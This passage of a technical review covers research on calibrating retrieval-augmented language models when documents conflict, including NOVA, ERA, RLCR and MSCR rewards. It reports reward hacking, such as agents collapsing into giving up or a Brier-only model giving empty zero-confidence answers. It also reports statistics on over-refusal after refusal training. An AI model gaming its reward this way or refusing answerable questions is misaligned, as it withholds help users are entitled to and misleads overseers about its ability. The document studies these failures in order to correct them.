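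A calibrated model could also use its uncertainty while it works. In the Synthetic Web experiment, GPT-5 barely searched more when the top result was false. A wrapper that lowered the confidence of the final answer would warn the user, but it would not find the missing evidence. CalibRAG shows that a wrapper can trigger another search. But a search agent also decides which pages to open, which claims to check and when to stop, and an external check on each of these decisions would add calls.

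Longer answers create a similar problem. A wrapper can attach a confidence of 55% to a report in which every sentence sounds certain, so the user has to guess which claims are doubtful. EvidentialRAG partly avoids this by telling the model to describe the disagreement between sources, but a report with thirty claims would need thirty assessments. A calibrated model could, in principle, express the right amount of doubt in each sentence as it wrote.

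Training does not guarantee any of these abilities. In the CalibRAG experiment, the separate forecaster, even without reranking, was much better calibrated than a baseline trained to state its own confidence. This is the best evidence here for correcting the system instead of the model, although the questions were not chosen for conflicting sources. Other researchers have trained models directly on such conflicts, in some cases teaching the model itself to produce evidence distributions like those in EvidentialRAG.

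## Supervised training on documents that disagree

In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) made one of the first attempts to train models to handle conflicting sources. They studied Fusion-in-Decoder, a question-answering model that reads up to 100 Wikipedia passages. It processes each passage separately, then uses all of them to write an answer.

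To create a conflict, the researchers took questions the model had answered correctly and replaced the answer in some passages with a random one of the same type. For example, they might change the year the Buffalo Bills won their division from 1995 to 1936. On Natural Questions, about 17 of the 100 passages originally contained the answer. When the researchers altered a random half of these, the model gave the original answer 52% of the time and the replacement 25%. Favouring memory is reasonable when the passages are evenly split.

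The model's reliance on so few passages is harder to justify. The researchers altered every relevant passage to support a different answer, except the three that carried the most weight in the model's attention (the mechanism that determines which text influences the output). The model still gave the original answer 69% of the time, even though about 14 passages supported the replacement.

The model's confidence responded weakly to altered passages. On Natural Questions, its token probability fell in 48% of cases when the researchers altered a quarter of the relevant passages, and in 52% when they altered all of them. On TriviaQA, the figures were 62% and 74%. These counts don't show how far confidence fell, and they may not track the same answer before and after the change. The paper describes them as confidence in the correct answer, but with every relevant passage altered, the model stopped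 giving the original answer 98% of the time, so confidence in that answer should have fallen in far more than 52% of cases.

The model also overlooked contradictions within a sentence. When the researchers changed "won" to "did not win" in every sentence that contained the answer, it still gave that answer 71% of the time.

### Learning when to withhold an answer

Chen and colleagues left the model's weights unchanged and trained a calibrator, a separate classifier that decides whether to show the model's answer. They trained it to withhold the answer when the passages conflicted. Like CalibRAG, the calibrator is a wrapper around the model, but its training data included conflicting passages.

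They created conflicts by swapping answers in passages, as above, by searching for two meanings of an ambiguous question, or by using the 2018 and 2021 copies of Wikipedia. Each test paired a consistent set of passages with a conflicting set for the same question. The first column of results is for ordinary questions, where the calibrator had to predict whether the answer was right.

| Conflicts in training | Ordinary questions | Swapped answers | Ambiguous questions | Outdated passages |
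|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 12.6% | 4.5% | 8.3% |
| Swapped answers | 63.6% | 98.6% | 13.6% | 28.6% |
| Ambiguous questions | 59.8% | 42.2% | 87.9% | 79.8% |
| Outdated passages | 59.1% | 37.2% | 40.4% | 92.9% |
| All three | 64.6% | 98.2% | 54.5% | 72.6% |

A calibrator that showed every answer would score 50% on the conflict tests if each set of passages counted separately. Some scores are far lower, so a pair probably counted as correct only when both decisions were right.

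The calibrator trained on swapped answers was almost perfect on new swaps but nearly useless on ambiguous questions. It may have learned to recognise signs of artificial swaps, which real conflicts lack. Ambiguous questions were better training data, despite having only 5,000 pairs to the swaps' 36,000. The test on outdated passages had just 55 pairs, so its scores are less certain.

Withholding the answer is also a crude response when the conflict comes only from an outdated page or an ambiguous question. Chen and colleagues present detecting conflicts as a first step toward systems that tell users about the different answers.

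### How NOVA makes its training examples

Liu and colleagues found that confidence barely fell when they added false passages, so they designed a training method called NOVA to correct this. They began with three rules. If any passage supports a wrong answer, the model should give the answer and confidence it would have given without passages. It should do the same if no passage contains the answer. If some passages are irrelevant, it should ignore them.

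The training questions come from HotpotQA. For each question, the researchers assembled three passages into one of three kinds of set:

- A conflicting set contains the correct passage and at least one false one.
- A consistent set contains the correct passage with unhelpful or irrelevant ones.
- An irrelevant set has no passage that answers the question.

The model to be trained then writes many responses. In each, it judges whether each passage can answer the question and whether the passages together point to one answer, then gives an answer and states its confidence. No stronger model writes these responses, though Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the misleading passages.

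Most of the work lies in filtering. The table shows how many responses remained after each step for two of the four models.

| Filter | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| All responses | 96,000 | 96,000 |
| Answer, confidence and judgements are readable | 78,200 | 94,898 |
| Judgements of the passages are correct | 35,255 | 31,065 |
| Reasoning considers the relevant rule | 28,790 | 26,221 |
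| Best match between confidence and outcome for each question | 4,895 | 3,609 |
| Question survived for all four models | 2,801 | 2,801 |
| Balanced across the three kinds of set | 1,945 | 1,945 |

The second filter removed 55% of Llama's readable responses and 67% of Qwen's, so both models often misjudged the passages. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on its own 1,945 remaining responses.

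The confidence filter can select overconfident responses. For each question, it keeps the response with the lowest Brier score, which favours confidence near 100% for right answers and near 0% for wrong ones. Suppose a model gets a question right in half its attempts, and its confidence varies from 50% to 90% whether or not it is right. The filter will keep a right answer at 90%, although 50% would be calibrated. The Brier score favours honest reporting on average, but not when the filter uses it to pick the best response after the outcome is known.

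### What the training changed

Liu and colleagues report that NOVA improved ECE by 10.9 percentage points in domain and 8.0 percentage points out of domain. The table below shows their results averaged over the four models, with ECE and then AUROC in each cell.

| Method | Three passages | Five passages | Three passages from embedding search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.405 / 0.66 | 0.277 / 0.67 | 0.492 / 0.63 |
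| Rules in the prompt, no training | 0.350 / 0.64 | 0.229 / 0.65 | 0.399 / 0.62 |
| Training on answers and confidence only | 0.406 / 0.65 | 0.261 / 0.67 | 0.507 / 0.61 |
| NOVA | 0.296 / 0.73 | 0.198 / 0.73 | 0.300 / 0.71 |

NOVA reduced ECE by a relative 27% with three passages and 29% with five. The 39% improvement the paper reports with embedding search is also relative, so it differs less from the other results than it appears to.

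"Out of domain" here means only that the model received five passages per question instead of three. Both the three-passage and five-passage tests included Natural Questions and Bamboogle, and neither dataset supplied training questions. The embedding-search results are better evidence of transfer, because the researchers trained on artificial passages and tested on real search results. But those results are averaged over all questions, whether or not the passages conflicted, so they don't show how much the model improved on real conflicts.

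In the three-passage test, putting the rules in the prompt achieved half of the ECE improvement without any training. But AUROC fell slightly, so the prompt made the models less confident overall without making their confidence a better indicator of which answers were wrong. NOVA improved both ECE and AUROC.

Training on the same answers and confidence figures, without the judgements and reasoning, left average ECE unchanged in the three-passage test. It helped Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B but harmed the two DeepSeek models, which normally reason at length before they answer. Training them on answers alone may have suppressed that reasoning. The comparison therefore supports training on reasoning, but it doesn't show that these particular judgements are essential.

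The paper's test of the individual rules is weaker. The researchers grouped the questions by the rule that applied, then replaced the original responses with NOVA's, one group at a time, and ECE fell each time. This shows the trained model was better calibrated in all three situations, but only training without one of the rules would show what that rule contributes.

NOVA maintained or improved average accuracy in three of the four models. Its ECE of about 0.30 is still above the 0.25 that earlier researchers considered unsatisfactory. Liu and colleagues did not test models larger than eight billion parameters.

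### When memory is the wrong fallback

NOVA's rule for conflicts is based on the assumption that the model cannot reliably tell which passage is true. Falling back on memory is therefore reasonable when two equally reliable passages disagree, but the rule applies whenever any passage supports a wrong answer. If four independent, reliable passages agree and a fifth contradicts them, the model should follow the four, but under the rule it would ignore all five.

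A model's memory is especially unreliable when the world has changed since training, which Liu and Roth identify as a common cause of conflicts between memory and documents. Search may then return an old page that matches the model's memory and a new page that contradicts both. A model following the rule would repeat the old answer, even though the new page could correct it.

The models' confidence in that memory is also unreliable. All four were even worse calibrated without passages than with them, so a model that followed the rule exactly would have had the same error.

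The training enforces the rule loosely. The filter requires only that the reasoning consider the rule, and the response need not match the answer the model gives without passages. The confidence filter then favors whatever turned out to be right. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may lower confidence without correcting the answer, and say that its purpose is to prevent overconfidence when the evidence is unreliable.

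### Labelling documents and the type of conflict

Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, train models to identify the kind of disagreement between documents. Before answering, the model writes a structured "trace" in which it labels each document as supporting an answer, partially supporting one, or irrelevant, and extracts a key fact. It then assigns the set of documents to one of Cattan and colleagues' five categories, such as outdated information or conflicting opinions. Finally, it gives an answer with citations or a fixed statement that the evidence is insufficient.

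The researchers fine-tuned four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on 862 examples. A group of language models had labelled the documents. On a sample of 100, those labels matched the majority view of human reviewers 92% of the time. The benchmark has 736 other examples, and 128 of them lack enough evidence for an answer.

The models improved most at recognising those 128 cases. Refusal F1 combines the share of a model's refusals that were appropriate with the share of cases calling for refusal in which it refused. With detailed instructions, this score rose from 0.26–0.43 before training to 0.83–0.93 after. With a 40-word prompt that did not describe the trace, the untrained models almost never refused, while the trained ones did about as well as they had with detailed instructions.

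The gains on conflict itself were smaller. With the short prompt, the share of responses that suited the type of disagreement rose by 3 to 6 percentage points. This is hard to judge, and the automatic graders agreed only moderately with people (0.41 on Cohen's kappa). Across four models and three prompts, the trained models adopted the right answer more often in only 7 of 12 cases, about what chance would produce. The training data contained only 20 examples of misinformation, so the models had little practice in rejecting false documents.

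Mishra and colleagues also trained two models on the same examples without the traces. With the short prompt, both did worse on every measure than the versions trained to write traces. This agrees with NOVA's result, although in both studies the better method also lets the model write more before it answers. The trace makes outputs about ten times longer.

The method does not address conflicts between the documents and the model's memory, and the model never outputs a probability. A conflict might be correctly identified in the trace and the user still left unsure how much to trust the answer.

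### Training on a measure of belief conflict

Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *ERA*, measure uncertainty during training. They sort questions into four groups by whether the model's memory contains the right answer and whether the retrieved text does. If either contains it, the training target is the right answer. If neither does, the target is "I don't know", and training penalises even a correct guess.

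They add two small output layers to the model. One reads the model's internal activations when it has the question and documents, and the other reads them when it has only the question. Each layer assigns evidence to the four groups, using the same division into belief and remaining uncertainty as EvidentialRAG. The method then adds the beliefs for the two groups in which the retrieved text contains the answer ("supported") and for the two in which it doesn't ("unsupported"). The conflict score is

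conflict = s₁ × u₂ + u₁ × s₂

where s and u are the beliefs in "supported" and "unsupported", without documents (1) and with them (2). Suppose the layer without documents puts 0.1 on supported and 0.7 on unsupported, while the layer with documents puts 0.8 on supported and 0.1 on unsupported. The conflict is 0.01 + 0.56, or 0.57. The remaining uncertainty with documents is 0.1.

The score determines how much each example counts in training:

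weight = 1 + γ × conflict × (1 − uncertainty with documents)

With the sensitivity γ set to 1, the example counts about 1.5 times as much as one without conflict. This weighting is meant to focus training on cases where the model's memory disagrees with strong retrieved evidence.

However, the score does not compare the answers. Both layers learn to predict the same group for each question, and one does so without seeing the documents. If a model's memorized answer is one name and the document gives another, but both layers predict "supported", the conflict score will be low. The score also has no separate term for two documents that contradict each other.

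ERA scored higher than an earlier training method, Divide-Then-Align, on the paper's overall measure, which combines the quality of answers and abstentions. The score rose from 0.465 to 0.545 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.524 to 0.604 for Llama-3.1-8B. Nearly all of Qwen's gain came from better answers, as its abstention score rose only from 0.517 to 0.520. Shin and colleagues also report lower ECE than with standard training in all four groups, but this comparison appears to use the added layers' predictions, which the user never sees.

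### The same documents under four training targets

Suppose a user asks who heads Amazon Web Services, and the model would answer "Andy Jassy" without retrieval. Search returns a recent page naming Matt Garman, an old page naming Jassy, and an irrelevant page about cloud storage. The table shows each method's training target for this case.

| Method | What the model or system should say |
|---|---|
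| Conflict calibrator (Chen and colleagues) | No answer |
| NOVA's rule | The passages disagree, so "Andy Jassy", with the confidence the model has from memory |
| Trace (Mishra and colleagues) | Two pages are relevant and one is outdated, so "Matt Garman", citing the recent page |
| ERA | "Matt Garman" |

The trace is the best response here because the dates settle the conflict. ERA reaches the same answer but doesn't tell the user that the sources disagree. NOVA's filter could also favour "Matt Garman" if one of the model's attempts gave that name with high confidence. This would reward the model for departing from the rule.

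The ranking changes if both relevant pages are undated and equally credible. The model's memory is then the only basis for choosing, as NOVA's rule assumes, and a calibrated confidence would show the user how weak that basis is. ERA's target would still be "Matt Garman", because the retrieved text contains the right answer, even though nothing in the evidence identifies it as right. Training on such targets can teach a model to guess when sources conflict.

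### Refusing too much

Models easily learn to say "I don't know", but they can learn to say it in the wrong situations. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* compared several kinds of refusal training on Qwen-2.5-7B. R-tuning trains the model to say "I don't know" to questions it cannot answer from memory. In-context fine-tuning adds documents to the training prompts.

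The first three columns of results show over-refusal, the share of questions that the model could answer from memory but refused. The last column shows the share of all responses that were right answers or proper refusals.

| Training | Over-refusal, no documents | Over-refusal, ten irrelevant documents | Over-refusal, one useful and nine irrelevant | Overall accuracy, one useful and nine irrelevant |
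|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 35.5% | 0% | 86.3% |
| R-tuning | 10.5% | 67.8% | 6.6% | 83.0% |
| In-context, irrelevant documents | 3.9% | 27.0% | 17.1% | 78.7% |
| In-context, useful documents | 0% | 0% | 0% | 82.7% |

Irrelevant documents made the original model refuse about a third of the questions it could answer, and R-tuning nearly doubled that share. R-tuning also worsened the Brier score with irrelevant documents, from 0.325 to 0.408. Training with useful documents eliminated these unnecessary refusals, but only because the model stopped refusing altogether, even when it did not have the answer. When one document was useful, all the trained versions had lower overall accuracy than the original model.

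A check outside the model recovered some of the lost answers. The researchers compared the model's uncertainty with and without documents, then let it answer from memory when the documents seemed to be the problem. For the version trained on irrelevant documents, over-refusal was 17.6% with this check, compared with 46.2% with a simple confidence threshold.

These documents were irrelevant rather than contradictory, so the experiment is indirect evidence about conflict. ERA's results show a similar problem: 49% of its Llama model's abstentions were on questions the model could have answered from memory or the documents. The trace-trained models did better, choosing correctly between answering and refusing in 93 to 98% of cases. Their training data included many disagreements that had an answer, which may have kept them from refusing whenever documents conflicted.

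### Source labels in pretraining

All of these methods train the model after it has learned most of what it knows, usually without a record of where each fact came from. Labelling sources earlier could help a model learn which ones to trust.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, placed each document's web address before its text during most of pretraining, then removed the addresses for the final stage. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched ordinary pretraining while using 33% less data. Adding a suitable address to the prompt could also steer the model. Wikipedia's address, for example, reduced harmful output. The model had therefore learned what kind of text to expect from a source, which is different from learning how often that source is right. The experiment did not test whether the model would prefer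 the more reliable source when two disagreed.

In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) attached an identifier to each document, then used instruction tuning to teach the model to cite the document behind an answer. This worked on synthetic data. A model that could do it reliably might detect that its memory and a retrieved page come from the same document, and avoid counting the same evidence twice. But knowing a source's identity does not show whether it is reliable, and the researchers did not train the model to weigh contradictory sources.

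*Implicit Meta-Learning May Lead Language Models to Trust More Reliable Sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) comes closest to addressing the question of trust. The researchers fine-tuned models on definitions of made-up names, such as a nonsense word that stood for Cleopatra, and on questions and answers about those names. Definitions marked with one random string agreed with the answers, while those marked with another did not. The researchers then trained the models on new definitions with the same two marks, but without questions. When asked about the new names, the models made more use of the definitions that carried the reliable mark.

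The models had learned which mark indicated reliable text, and they applied this to new facts. The effect also appeared in models trained from scratch and tended to be stronger in larger ones. But the marks were perfectly consistent, unlike real websites, which are right about some things and wrong about others. The main experiment also gave each new name only one definition and measured which definitions the models learned. To test conflict, researchers would have to give one name two definitions with different marks, then check which one the model follows and whether its confidence falls.

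## Reinforcement learning that scores confidence

Training a model on example responses requires someone to decide in advance how the model should respond to each conflict, and researchers disagree about that. Reinforcement learning needs only a rule for scoring responses. The model attempts the same question several times, the rule scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. If the score, called the reward, depends on stated confidence as well as on the answer, the model could learn how much doubt a conflict justifies.

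### Rewarding only right answers

The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose two equally reliable pages disagree and the model's memory supports neither, so the model has a 50% chance of being right. Its expected reward is 0.5 whether it states 50% confidence or 99%, because the reward doesn't depend on stated confidence. It gets 0 if it abstains, so guessing earns more on average.

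Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that if a grader gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes. This also applies to RAG, since guessing still has the higher expected score when the search doesn't settle the question. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Tuning a model to do well on such benchmarks therefore trains it to guess when it is unsure.

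Kalai and colleagues propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. A penalty of t ÷ (1 − t) points makes answering worthwhile only when confidence is above t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points (the September 2025 version of the paper gives 2, which contradicts its own formula). A model that is only 50% confident because its sources conflict then scores better on average by abstaining. But abstaining doesn't show whether its confidence is 10% or 70%, since it should abstain in both cases.

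*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) measured how rewarding only correct answers during training affects stated confidence. This training raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on HotpotQA from 39.7% to 63.0% and lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.53 to 0.37. Adding accuracy and ECE suggests that average confidence rose from about 93% to 100%, which would mean ECE fell only because more answers were right. After training, the model's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.50). On six other question sets, accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

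### Adding a Brier score to the reward

Damani and colleagues' remedy, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), subtracts a Brier score from the reward for a right answer:

reward = c − λ(q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, q is the stated confidence, and λ sets how much calibration counts. Damani and colleagues use λ = 1, and Xuan and colleagues later tried a smaller value.

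To find the best confidence to state, suppose the answer has probability p of being right. The expected reward is

p − λ[p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p − λp(1 − p) − λ(q − p)²

Only the last term depends on q. It is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right.

The calculations below apply the published formulas to made-up cases and do not come from either paper. In the conflict between two equal pages, the model's chance of being right, p, is 0.5 whichever page it follows. With λ = 1, its average reward is 0.09 if it states 90% confidence and 0.25 if it states 50%, so stating confidence that matches the split evidence nearly triples the reward.

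The reward also has to favour the more probable answer. With λ = 1 and honest confidence, an answer with probability p has an expected reward of p². In the earlier Bayesian example, one source of reliability 0.8 raised the probability of B to 73% and lowered that of A to 27%, so the expected reward is 0.53 for answering B and 0.07 for answering A. Damani and colleagues prove that both properties hold in general, so among the answers a model could give with honest confidence, the most probable one earns the most.

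A calibration score alone does not have this second property. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on only the Brier score, its accuracy fell to 0%. The model gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated even though its answers were useless.

Some proper scoring rules fail even when the reward includes a term for right answers. The logarithmic score has unlimited penalties, so an unsure model can get a higher reward by giving an obviously wrong answer with zero confidence. In a toy task where the model predicted the next draw from an unknown distribution, training with the logarithmic score reduced accuracy to 0%, compared with 34.4% with the Brier score. The danger depends on the task, since the logarithmic version reached 59.5% on HotpotQA.

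### Confidence when evidence is missing

For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues altered 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires two relevant paragraphs to answer. They kept both paragraphs for a third of the questions, removed one for another third, and removed both for the rest. Every question came with eight paragraphs in total. The model had to give an answer, analyse what might be wrong with it, and state its confidence.

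The table compares the trained model with a model rewarded only for right answers, and with a separate classifier of the same size that predicts whether that second model's answers are right. The HotpotQA test included both relevant paragraphs.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | ECE on six other sets | AUROC on six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
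| The same model with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR brought calibration error close to zero while barely reducing accuracy. The separate classifier was nearly as well calibrated on HotpotQA, which supports the earlier argument for correcting the system instead of the model, but it was much worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones on unfamiliar questions. It also required a second large model.

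Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from asking the model to analyse its uncertainty. Adding the analysis prompt to the model rewarded only for right answers lowered its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing the analysis from the RLCR model raised its ECE only from 0.03 to 0.09 and roughly halved the length of its responses. The gain was smaller on Qwen3-8B, a newer model, where RLCR reached an ECE of 0.23, compared with 0.36 for rewarding only right answers.

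Damani and colleagues also tested whether a model's stated confidence is consistent across conflicting answers. They sampled several responses to each question, averaged the confidence stated for each different answer, and added up those averages. If only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 100%. Qwen3-8B in the biomedical study far exceeded this limit when it answered yes and then no to the same question, with nearly 100% confidence each time. RLCR kept the totals close to 100% on HotpotQA, but they rose above that on unfamiliar question sets, so the trained model could still give contradictory answers with high confidence.

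### When giving up looks safer than trying

With λ = 1, an honest attempt at a hard question earns barely more reward than no attempt. If the model has a 20% chance of being right and states 20% confidence, its average reward is 0.04, compared with 0 for deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence.

The gap reverses if the model is overconfident enough. With λ = 1, the expected reward simplifies to q(2p − q), which is negative when stated confidence is more than twice the chance of being right. A model that always states 90% therefore has a negative expected reward on any question it has less than a 45% chance of answering correctly. Lowering its confidence while still trying would improve its reward the most, but giving up would also improve it.

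Xuan and colleagues noticed the small margin and designed the margin-separated calibration reward (MSCR) to widen it. A right answer earns

1 + β₁[1 − (1 − q)²]

and a wrong answer earns

−β₂q²

The weights β₁ and β₂ are both positive. The reward is at least 1 for a right answer, even with zero confidence, and at most 0 for a wrong one.

To find the best confidence to state, take the expected reward and set its slope with respect to q to zero:

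2pβ₁(1 − q) − 2(1 − p)β₂q = 0

q = pβ₁ ÷ [pβ₁ + (1 − p)β₂]

This equals p only if the two weights are equal or p is 0 or 1. In an evenly split conflict, the best confidence to state is 75% if β₁ is three times β₂, and 25% if β₂ is three times β₁. Unequal weights therefore train the model to be overconfident or underconfident. In describing the reward, Xuan and colleagues do not give the weights they used.

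With equal weights, MSCR is a constant multiple of the RLCR reward with a smaller λ. If both weights are β, the equivalent λ is β ÷ (1 + β), so weights of 0.5 correspond to λ = 1/3 and weights of 1 correspond to λ = 1/2. The table shows the expected rewards for some of these choices.

| Chance of being right | Stated confidence | Right answers only | RLCR, λ = 1 | RLCR, λ = 1/3 | MSCR, β₁ = β₂ = 1 |
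|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| 20% | 90% | 0.20 | −0.45 | −0.02 | −0.25 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 0% (deliberately wrong) | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both alternatives reward an honest attempt at a hard question clearly more than giving up, but a model that is still overconfident can score better by giving up. If it states 90% confidence, an attempt beats giving up only when the chance of being right exceeds 45% with λ = 1, 29% with this version of MSCR, or 21% with λ = 1/3.

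### Search agents trained to state their confidence

Xuan and colleagues found in their pilot study that ordinary search training raises confidence in wrong answers. They then used each of the calibration rewards to train three search agents, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Each cell below gives accuracy on Natural Questions, then ECE.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B |
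|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 43.1% / 0.528 | 45.7% / 0.452 | 61.1% / 0.363 |
| RLCR, λ = 1 | 22.3% / 0.091 | 28.5% / 0.115 | 65.2% / 0.221 |
| RLCR, λ = 1/3 | 44.5% / 0.307 | 44.2% / 0.274 | 67.7% / 0.281 |
| MSCR | 45.5% / 0.303 | 45.5% / 0.272 | 69.3% / 0.238 |

With λ = 1, the two smaller agents became well calibrated by getting far more questions wrong. The 3-billion-parameter agent's accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.3%, while its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.528 to 0.091. The largest agent kept its accuracy on Natural Questions but lost 6 points on HotpotQA and 16 on SimpleQA-verified, a question set it wasn't trained on.

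The smallest agent's low ECE does not seem to reflect skill at expressing degrees of doubt. Its ECE and Brier score were both 0.091, and its AUROC was 0.941. An agent would get the same figures if it stated 0% confidence on 69% of the questions and got them all wrong, then stated 100% on the other 31% and got 71% of those right. The same all-or-nothing pattern reproduces the agent's AUROC on the other two question sets. When sources are evenly split, an agent like this would either give up or claim certainty instead of reporting 50% confidence.

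Xuan and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the agent found a way to score well without doing the task. But giving up did not earn the highest reward. With λ = 1, an agent's average reward is its accuracy minus its Brier score. On Natural Questions, that is 0.132 for the 3-billion-parameter agent trained with this reward and 0.152 for the one trained with MSCR. Across the three agents and the two question sets used in training, the MSCR version would have earned more under this reward in five of the six comparisons, so the agents trained with λ = 1 apparently got stuck on a poor strategy.

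Initial overconfidence may explain how the models got stuck. Under the λ = 1 reward, the 3-billion-parameter agent trained only on right answers would have averaged −0.088, so it would have scored higher by giving up on every question. The 4-billion-parameter agent would have averaged 0.019 and the 7-billion-parameter agent 0.244, which fits the order in which the models collapsed. The comparison is rough because the calibration training started from the original models, not from these agents.

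MSCR avoided the collapse and improved calibration for all three agents. ECE on SimpleQA-verified fell from 0.610 to 0.192 for the smallest agent and from 0.441 to 0.150 for the largest, with little change in accuracy. AUROC also rose in every comparison, so MSCR did more than lower all the confidence scores. A method that rescales confidence after training reduced ECE only slightly, but it was a weak baseline because Xuan and colleagues fixed the strength of the rescaling in advance instead of fitting it to data.

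They credit MSCR's success to the strict separation between the rewards for right and wrong answers. But λ = 1/3 also separates the two, since a right answer earns at least 2/3 and a wrong one at most 0. MSCR beat λ = 1/3 in all nine comparisons, by 0.4 to 4.0 points of accuracy and 0.002 to 0.043 of ECE. This advantage is small and may come from MSCR's particular weights.

The agents trained with MSCR also remained overconfident. Unequal weights could cause part of the remaining error, but on Natural Questions the 3-billion-parameter agent had almost the same ECE when trained with λ = 1/3, a setting that rewards honest confidence.

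Xuan and colleagues tested whether the improvement would transfer by connecting the agents to live web search, where results are noisier than the Wikipedia passages the agents saw in training. On SimpleQA-verified, the MSCR agents scored 76.2%, 85.0% and 71.0%, each within one point of the corresponding agent trained only on right answers, and Xuan and colleagues report that the MSCR agents were better calibrated. *CAS* (2026) argues that training models to state their confidence works poorly in search agents because tool calls keep interrupting the generated text. The MSCR results are evidence against that as a general rule, though all three agents were small.

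### When disagreement becomes a signal

None of these rewards refers to the documents. A model trained with them learns to lower its confidence when sources disagree only if doing so raises its reward, and whether it does depends on the training questions.

Suppose the training questions match the earlier example, in which half have conflicting documents and the model gets 50% of those right and 90% of the others. With λ = 1, a model that ignores the difference and always states 70% earns 0.49 on average. A model that states 90% when the documents agree and 50% when they conflict earns 0.53. The gain from noticing disagreement is

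λ × s(1 − s) × d²

where s is the share of training questions with conflicting documents and d is the difference in accuracy between the two kinds. Here the gain is 0.04. If only 2% of the questions had conflicting documents, it would fall to about 0.003, and other ways of raising the reward could easily outweigh it. If the model were equally accurate with and without a conflict, there would be nothing to gain.

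Damani and colleagues' experiment follows this principle for missing evidence. They removed relevant paragraphs to create training questions on which incomplete evidence predicted mistakes, so a model that detected the gap could earn a higher reward. But they used only paragraphs from the original dataset and added no false ones. The training rewarded doubt about missing evidence, not the ability to weigh two documents that both contain an answer.

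Xuan and colleagues trained their agents on a fixed 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Its pages sometimes contradict each other, but the researchers did not add conflicts or vary how often they occurred. The agents could improve their reward by learning that they were overconfident in general and that some kinds of question were harder than others. This would explain the lower ECE and higher AUROC even if the agents did not respond to disagreement between pages.

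The setup may even have rewarded confidence in outdated documents. Natural Questions dates from 2019, close to the date of the Wikipedia copy. If a model had learned a more recent fact during its original training, the reference answer would often match the older document instead. An agent trained on these questions could then confidently repeat an old page to a user who wanted the current answer.

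The live web test does not show whether the improvement holds when sources conflict. Real search results contain conflicts, but the reported figures average over all questions, so most of the improvement could come from questions whose sources agreed. A better test would give an MSCR agent the Synthetic Web questions, with and without the planted article, and check whether its confidence falls along with its accuracy.

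Adding conflicts to the training questions would help only if they resembled real ones. Chen and colleagues' calibrator learned to detect swapped answers almost perfectly but was nearly useless on ambiguous questions. An agent trained with reinforcement learning could learn the same kind of shortcut. For instance, if one language model wrote all the false passages, the agent could get a high reward by recognising that model's style without learning anything about the disagreement.

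The proportion of false documents in training also affects calibration. If the model resolves half of the conflicts correctly in training, it learns from the reward to state 50% confidence when documents conflict. If it then uses a search engine that returns fewer false pages, and resolves 80% of conflicts correctly, it will be underconfident by 30 points unless it can tell from the documents that they are more reliable. A training set therefore needs conflicts of varying difficulty, including some that the model can settle from dates or sources and some that it can't.

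*CalibraRL* (2026) applies confidence-calibrated reinforcement learning to RAG. Here too, the training questions determine which signs of error the model learns to use.

### What a model must try before it can learn

Even with suitable questions, a model can't learn a behaviour it never tries. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a text puzzle where the right response to the evidence is known exactly. A key normally opens a chest 80% of the time, so a failed attempt may be bad luck. But in 5% of cases the rule has changed, and the key never works while another tool, such as a hammer, does. By Bayes' rule, one failure raises the probability of a changed rule from 5% to 21%, and a second raises it to 57%. Trying the hammer is better once this probability passes 44%.

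The researchers trained small language models from scratch on nine million games played by a program that followed Bayes' rule. They then applied reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for escaping the room and 0 otherwise. The table shows the share of probability the models assigned to the hammer instead of the key.

| Failures of the key | Bayes' rule | Model before reinforcement learning | Model after reinforcement learning |
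|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% |
| 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% |

Before reinforcement learning, the models' probabilities matched the evidence almost perfectly. Training improved their decisions, closing 74 to 95% of the gap in reward between the original models and the best possible strategy, but their probabilities no longer matched the evidence. Rewarding only success can therefore teach a model to follow evidence that contradicts its prior belief, but stop its probabilities from reflecting how strong that evidence is.

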